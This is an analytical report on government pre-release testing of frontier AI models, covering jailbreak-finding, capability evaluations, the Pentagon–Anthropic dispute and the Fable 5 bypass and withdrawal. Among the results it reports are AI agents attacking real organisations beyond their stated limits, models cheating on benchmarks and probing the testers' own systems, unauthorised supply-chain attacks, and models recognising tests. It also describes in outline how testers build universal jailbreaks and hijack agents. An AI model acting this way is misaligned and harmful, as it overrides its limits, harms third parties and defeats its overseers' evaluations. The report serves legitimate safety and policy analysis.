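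When testers find a jailbreak, they usually want the developer to change the safeguards quickly. But if the armed forces already rely on the same model, that change might need government approval first. Agencies could avoid the problem by running a separate version, though they would then have to make sure it also received the fix.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so an agency could stop buying from a developer but keep testing its models.

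### The Pentagon dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a court opinion.

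The government argues that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that distrusts a product can decline to buy it, and that the law requires agencies to consider such milder steps first.

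Two courts have reached opposite results on separate designations that the Pentagon made under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" and pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

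On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

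Both rulings allow the Pentagon to refuse a product whose restrictions it dislikes, but they differ on whether it may also use a security label to shut the supplier out of its contractors' work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The D.C. Circuit's decision stands until it does, and observers expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

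The case is about buying AI, but it could affect testing because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A developer might want the agency to promise to use an unreleased model only for tests. But the developer now knows that insisting on limits in a purchase contract led to a supply chain label, and that an appeals court has upheld one such label. The ruling may not apply to testing, since it concerned a product already built into military systems.

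### Terms that would settle responsibility for a missed flaw

If a criminal attacks a hospital using a jailbreak that government testers missed before the developer released the model, five kinds of contract term would help establish who is accountable for the damage.

| Term | What it would settle | Found in a public document? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the test | Whether the testers had to look for this kind of flaw at all | In outline only: the order covers cyber capabilities, and Anthropic offers tests of both models and safeguards |
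| Duty of care | How thorough the testers and the developer had to be, and for whose benefit | No |
| Warranty | Whether anyone guaranteed the safeguards or the test results | No |
| Indemnity | Who pays if the hospital sues | No |
| Duty to report later findings | Who must warn whom about a flaw found after the test, and how soon | In part: Anthropic promises to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks |

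Scope is the most important term because the others depend on it. Testers who agreed to spend two weeks attacking a model's safeguards may have missed a jailbreak, but testers who agreed only to measure its hacking skill with the safeguards off did not miss one in any useful sense. The public descriptions are too general to show which kind of testing was agreed.

The published terms on reporting are one-sided. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but no agency has publicly promised to tell a developer about a flaw it discovers months later while using the model. NIST mentions only "information-sharing", and under the order the government can decide whether to share its assessments.

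The hospital would get little help from the existing texts. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind both state that they are not legally binding. The American order creates no rights enforceable against the government "or any other person", so the hospital could not use it against the developer either. The missing terms may be in the unpublished agreements or in the framework, though the framework's seven pages leave little room for detailed rules on liability. If they are in neither, a court would have to rely on general law.

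## How government testers examine a model, and why they miss flaws

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have published enough of their work to show how governments test models. Most of the published tests concern hacking. Capability evaluations and safeguard tests work quite differently, and one model may go through both.

### How a capability evaluation works

Testers start from a threat model, a description of who might misuse an AI model, against what target and with what result. In one public example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) prioritizes three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw that lets malicious code spread by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. OpenAI believes criminal groups and mid-tier states currently lack some of the skill, staff, hardware or money for such operations.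 Testers therefore check whether the model would supply what these groups and states lack.

Testers can't attack a real bank, so they choose tasks that stand in for parts of an attack. AISI's "narrow" tasks each test a single skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. It also has two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must take over step by step. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step company network that AISI used for Mythos Preview, and "Cooling Tower" simulates industrial control systems.

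Other tasks start from a known vulnerability and require the model to build an exploit for it. CAISI (2026) has used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running an attacker's program.

A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and shows it the results. On the cyber ranges, testers also give the model access to the network, so the test begins as if an attacker had already broken in.

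AISI has also let models use the open internet in some tests, as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this went wrong. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test, and they found that some of the AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI identified 19 such events, and OpenAI says two of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' instructions had named several systems as off limits.

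AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it could resume most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These limits make testing safer, but a model may look less capable than it is if testers give it less access than an attacker would.

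Testers next try to bring out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. This often requires a version that refuses less. For the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI two checkpoints each (saved copies of the model made during development). One was close to the launch version, and the other refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts used the first and switched to the second when the first refused.

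The testers also limit how much text the model may process, measured in tokens, which are a little shorter than words. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when comparing new models with old ones, up to 50 million on its harder narrow tasks, and up to 100 million on the ranges.

### Scoring and comparison

A capture-the-flag task is easy to score because the model either submits the right flag or doesn't. Results vary from one try to the next, so testers repeat each task. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate was 66.7% on a single try and 90.5% when a task counted as solved if any of five tries worked. The five-try rate is a better guide to the danger if an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed. If a failed attempt would set off an alarm, the single-try rate is more useful.

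Both of GPT-5.5's scores have wide margins of error, about 16 and 13 percentage points. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4% and 71.4%, also with wide margins, so the ranges overlap. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on its narrow tasks, but the lead was within the margin of error.

A model can submit a correct flag without having the skill being tested. CAISI found models solving tasks by looking up published solutions online. On Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking challenges, it found three cases with OpenAI's GPT-5 and one with o3. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It used an automated monitor to look for cheating and warned that the monitor may have missed some cases. In one test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service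 to try to get into AISI's testing systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

To interpret a score, testers compare it with earlier models and with people. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out a model's time horizon: the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes under the 2.5-million-token limit, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

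In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling every year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which amounts to almost a sixfold rise in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

AISI cannot say by how much, because its tests are now nearly too easy for the models. Only six of its narrow tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Other testers have the same problem. Models now reach top scores within months on tests "intended to be challenging for years", according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

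After scoring, the testers report to the developer, which may send back a changed version for a retest.

### What the capability tests found

In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote two years later. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly. They published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 that December, according to AISI.

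In May 2026 AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. The rise could be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Outsiders also confused the two versions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of an early internal version. The partners in Project Glasswing received the stronger April version.

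OpenAI reported in April that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, and AISI reported in May that the model completed it three times in 10. AISI did not explain the difference, which means little with so few attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in 10 attempts about 38% of the time, and at least three times about 32% of the time. AISI thought the April result might show that GPT-5.5 could attack at least a small company network on its own, if the network had weak defences and the attacker already had access to it.

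CAISI was less impressed by GPT-5.5. Its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model to find vulnerabilities, exploit them and choose targets, but it beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's automated tests. Both findings can be true, since a model's new skills may add little for an expert working alongside it but a lot for someone who leaves it to work alone.

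The institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its release on 16 July 2026. They published their findings a week later. On average, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed every step in one of 10 attempts.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached the last stage, which is running an attacker's own code. The best models reached that stage for about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

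These numbers are preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. They still show how quickly a dangerous skill can spread. In April, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By July, four publicly released American models had also completed it, as had a Chinese model that Moonshot planned to let anyone download within days.

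The AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months for open models released through most of 2025. A government that learns of a new skill through early access may therefore have only a few months before the skill is available in a model with no effective safeguards.

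### How safeguard tests work

For a safeguard test, the developer may supply a list of harmful requests and a guide to scoring the answers. The testers then look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. OpenAI says these matter most for hacking, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each one would soon make the work too slow and costly.

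A jailbreak can also degrade a model's answers so much that they become useless, so testers check how well the model still performs. OpenAI did this with the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found for GPT-5.6. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance on them.

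OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers also check conversations for dangerous topics and pass suspicious ones to a second AI model, which reads them more closely and can block an answer. The company can ban an account that keeps triggering the filters. The monitoring system caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of cyber examples, a figure that doesn't include the model's own refusals.

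Government testers often see more of these layers than an attacker would. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This access speeds up testing because the testers know why an attack failed, so an attacker without it would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak.

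### What the safeguard tests found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed early account. It covers ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use websites on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked before it attacked the released product.

The team found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

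AISI worked on a different part of the same product, its safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August, its testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week. They had prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed, and OpenAI turned off the system that bans accounts.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its rules, and retraining classifiers. Towards the end of the testing, AISI needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

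The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

The 2026 results do not show another rise of that size. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, apparently without losing skill. The figures from different years are not strictly comparable, because the testers' access and experience changed along with the safeguards.

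OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported before GPT-5.6's public launch. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. If testers find new jailbreaks in every round, blocking the old ones has made attacks harder but hasn't removed the underlying weakness.

| Test | Time the testers had | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's security, CAISI, 2025 | Early access of unknown length, then testing after release | Fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day |
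| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, AISI, 2025 | About three months | Changed the product, rule enforcement and classifiers |
| Mythos Preview's cyber skills, AISI, 2026 | Not public | Nothing reported |
| GPT-5.5's cyber skills, CAISI and AISI, 2026 | Not public | Nothing reported |
| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, AISI, 2026 | Not public; the jailbreak took six hours | Updated the safeguards several times |
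| Kimi K3's cyber skills, AISI and CAISI, 2026 | A week between release and first results | Nothing reported |
| GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, AISI, 2026 | Several rounds of unknown length | Worked to block each reported jailbreak |

The capability tests led to no reported changes. This is less worrying than it looks, because a developer can't easily remove a model's hacking skills without also making it worse at fixing software. The developer can instead strengthen the safeguards or restrict who gets the model.

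### Too little time

A short test can miss a flaw even if the testers do everything right. Suppose a jailbreak takes a skilled person 200 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A team with 100 hours would miss it about 61% of the time. Attackers who spent 2,000 hours between them would miss it about one time in 22,000.

Developers' release schedules make testers more likely to miss flaws. Four private testing firms got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, 23 days before OpenAI released it to trusted partners and 36 days before the public launch. In that time they had to find jailbreaks, wait for fixes and attack the new version. OpenAI did not give the dates of AISI's rounds, but it said AISI would continue testing the model after launch.

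Automation can allow more attempts in the same number of days. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, yet AISI's testers still found others, often within hours. The extra computing power apparently did not replace skilled attackers who could see in detail how the safeguards worked.

### Weak elicitation

Testers can also miss a dangerous skill when test conditions keep the model from showing it. Under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest narrow tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved that task on every attempt.

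AISI keeps the limit because without it the best models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. It also uses a simple scaffold, which lowers scores further. These choices are reasonable for measuring a trend but poor for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because an attacker with money would raise the limit and build a better scaffold.

Elicitation matters for safeguards too, because a safeguard may hold against the methods testers know but fail against a better one. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards that passed earlier tests had not been tested against this technique.

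### Narrow scope

Testers rarely find flaws they are not looking for. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent needed expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI. Security specialists alone might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities involved as harmless, as CAISI's team first did, and AI specialists alone might never have found them.

The list of requests also limits what a safeguard test can show. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on all the malicious requests that OpenAI supplied, so the list was enough to expose the problem. If the safeguards had held, the result would have been weaker evidence, because OpenAI chose the requests and had probably built the safeguards with similar ones in mind.

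The cyber ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and its designers deliberately built in a route to the end, so a model that completes it might still fail against a well-run company. The range also does not test some dangerous skills, such as writing convincing messages that get staff to reveal their passwords, so a model might be dangerous even if it fails. AISI plans to add ranges with active defences.

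The July 2026 incident exposed a different gap. AISI was measuring how well the agents could hack when it learned that some would attack systems outside the exercise. It has since tested for this directly. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target relies on.

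### Changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model and its safeguards. AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, in April, suggested that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, but a newer checkpoint later did. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump sharply without a new release, because later versions of the same model can be much stronger.

Safeguards change even more often, partly because of the testing itself. After AISI reported its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times and sent a new version. That version had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks outside testers had found and verified in separate campaigns. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but AISI could not try new ones on the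 public version.

Developers also adjust safeguards after launch to reduce false alarms. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledged that they would hinder some legitimate users and promised to reduce the problem while keeping the protection strong. Each adjustment could open a gap that did not exist when AISI tested.

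### Secrecy that keeps out other testers

Different teams find different flaws, as CAISI and AISI did with ChatGPT Agent. If two teams each have an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that both miss it is only 9%. A developer can remove that benefit by withholding a model from one of the teams. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI caused concern inside the institute and the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

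The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for the agency's classified benchmark and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessors.

Companies' own tests can be just as hard to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because the results depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools.

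Tests are better when some of their tasks are secret. CAISI caught models looking up Cybench solutions, which were available because other people had published them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data. Testers can keep tasks away from the models and still share the model and the results with other qualified testers. AISI and CAISI showed this when they tested Kimi K3 together on both public and private tasks.

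### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Testers would then draw the wrong conclusion from its good behaviour.

Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, found that 22.1% of its GPT-5.5 samples included remarks showing at least moderate awareness of a possible alignment test, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figures for pre-release versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%. Apollo did not find that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the earlier models it had tested. But the remarks made some of GPT-5.5's good results harder to interpret, because Apollo could not tell how the model would have acted without them.

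AISI has found a broader decline in how well people can oversee AI agents. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) describes AISI's tests of frontier models before release. It reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

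This affects the tests as well as later use. Testers rely on a model's actions and written reasoning to work out why it did something, including whether it was trying its best. As those become less informative, a test that finds no problems is less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier. The problem is less serious when a test does find something bad, because a model that completes a simulated attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the exercise.

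### What 3,000 failed attempts can prove

Testers sometimes report that every attack they tried on a safeguard failed. What this proves depends on the number of attempts. Suppose they make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the probability that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, statisticians usually set this at 5%:

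(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is the 95% upper bound. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, so dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate bound whenever that number is large. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but testers cannot establish that from 3,000 failures.

Even a success rate of 0.1% matters for a popular model, because the model receives a great many requests. At that rate, a million later attempts would produce about 1,000 successes. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million attempts without a success.

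The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6. Its best automated jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on 0% after the company strengthened the safeguards. If the 0% came from 100 independent tasks, the jailbreak's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The result also doesn't measure how often other jailbreaks would succeed.

The calculation also assumes that later attempts will resemble the ones in the test. This assumption is wrong when attackers learn from each failure and change their approach, because their thousandth attempt may have a much better chance than their first. Once one of them finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, and their success rate could jump from below 0.1% to nearly 100% until the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak.

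The test attempts may not be independent either. If 3,000 attempts consist of 30 methods with 100 small variations each, and variations of the same method tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively tried only 30 things. The upper bound on the share of such methods that work is then about 10%, a hundred times higher than if all 3,000 attempts were independent.

Defenders can adapt too. A developer can ban an account after repeated warnings, which ends an attacker's search early unless the attacker can keep opening new accounts. For these reasons, the hours of skilled work needed to find a universal jailbreak are usually a better measure of a safeguard than the share of attempts it blocks. AISI's experts took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, but they had unusual access. An outsider might need much longer, though only one has to succeed and publish the method for others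 to use it.

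## The Fable 5 case: a bypass found after government testing

Amazon researchers got past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its public launch on 9 June 2026. By then the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until 1 July.

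Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to its Project Glasswing partners.

### What testers found before the launch

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second, a classifier, makes the final decision on anything suspicious. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic set the classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

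The safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them. SC Media also gives the results of deliberate attacks:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single, simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours trying to create ransomware | No success |
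| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a Firefox vulnerability, against an earlier version of the safeguards |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | No success with single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 exchanges, going back a step when blocked | 5.4% success on mostly simple tasks, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |
| UK AISI | About two days | Partial progress towards a universal jailbreak |

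10a Labs and Trajectory Labs tested the safeguards on Opus 4.8, so their results are weaker evidence about Fable 5 itself.

UK AISI made the most progress against the launch version. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days the method also worked for some multi-step actions, though not for a complete long attack. AISI described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window" and warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by the hours taken.

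Anthropic disclosed AISI's progress on launch day. It said preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. The company therefore launched Fable 5 knowing that a skilled team could get it to help find vulnerabilities. The testers apparently missed the simpler method that Amazon found.

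It is unclear how much of the testing the US government did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, has a section on UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards but no section named after a US agency.

### From Amazon's report to the withdrawal

Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to review a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and the model identified several vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

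*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the finding reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

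An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

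The government had not objected to the launch beforehand, although Anthropic had told it the date several times, according to a source close to the company. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post linked officials' loss of trust in Anthropic to Project Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

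### How serious was the bypass?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

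Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the finding, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just lost its newest product. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it wrote that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

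These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because it might let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities in harder code that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its post gives no results for harder code.

Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. She had read the report, but Anthropic gave it to her, so she was not a fully independent reviewer. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 security professionals signed a letter saying that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting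 flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is evidence about what other models can do in general, rather than about this bypass.

The government published no technical evidence of its own. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evaluations behind the order and the names of those who had contributed. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem first.

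The available evidence supports Anthropic's position on the seriousness of what Amazon demonstrated. It is less clear whether Anthropic was reckless. It launched the model soon after UK AISI made progress towards a much broader jailbreak in a short test, which somewhat supports the charge of overconfidence. But a developer can't train and check a new classifier in 90 minutes, so by the afternoon of 12 June the request to fix or withdraw the model was effectively a request to withdraw it.

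The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to get past. Concern about who was using Mythos would explain it better. However, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

### The export-control letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send such a letter without publishing it or consulting the public. It has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

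The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. The restriction on foreign nationals in the United States relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and breaking the order could have brought criminal and civil penalties. It therefore cut off all users, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the flaw.

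The legal basis was doubtful. One regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Yet the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security.

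It is less clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Users send a prompt and receive an answer, but never get the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology is not a "release", and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

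The department could reply that access gradually transfers the technology, because a rival can use a model's answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

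Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. He considers the government's authority plausible but uncertain. This argument would fit an order against particular outputs better than the actual order, which named the models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

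The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the model's weights and weakest for ordinary users, who were most of the people affected. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

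Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, in a second letter that allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The version without cyber safeguards, Mythos 5, therefore returned before Fable 5, though only to organisations the government had approved. The controls ended on 30 June, when Anthropic announced the expanded early access and other commitments described earlier. Fable 5 returned the next day.

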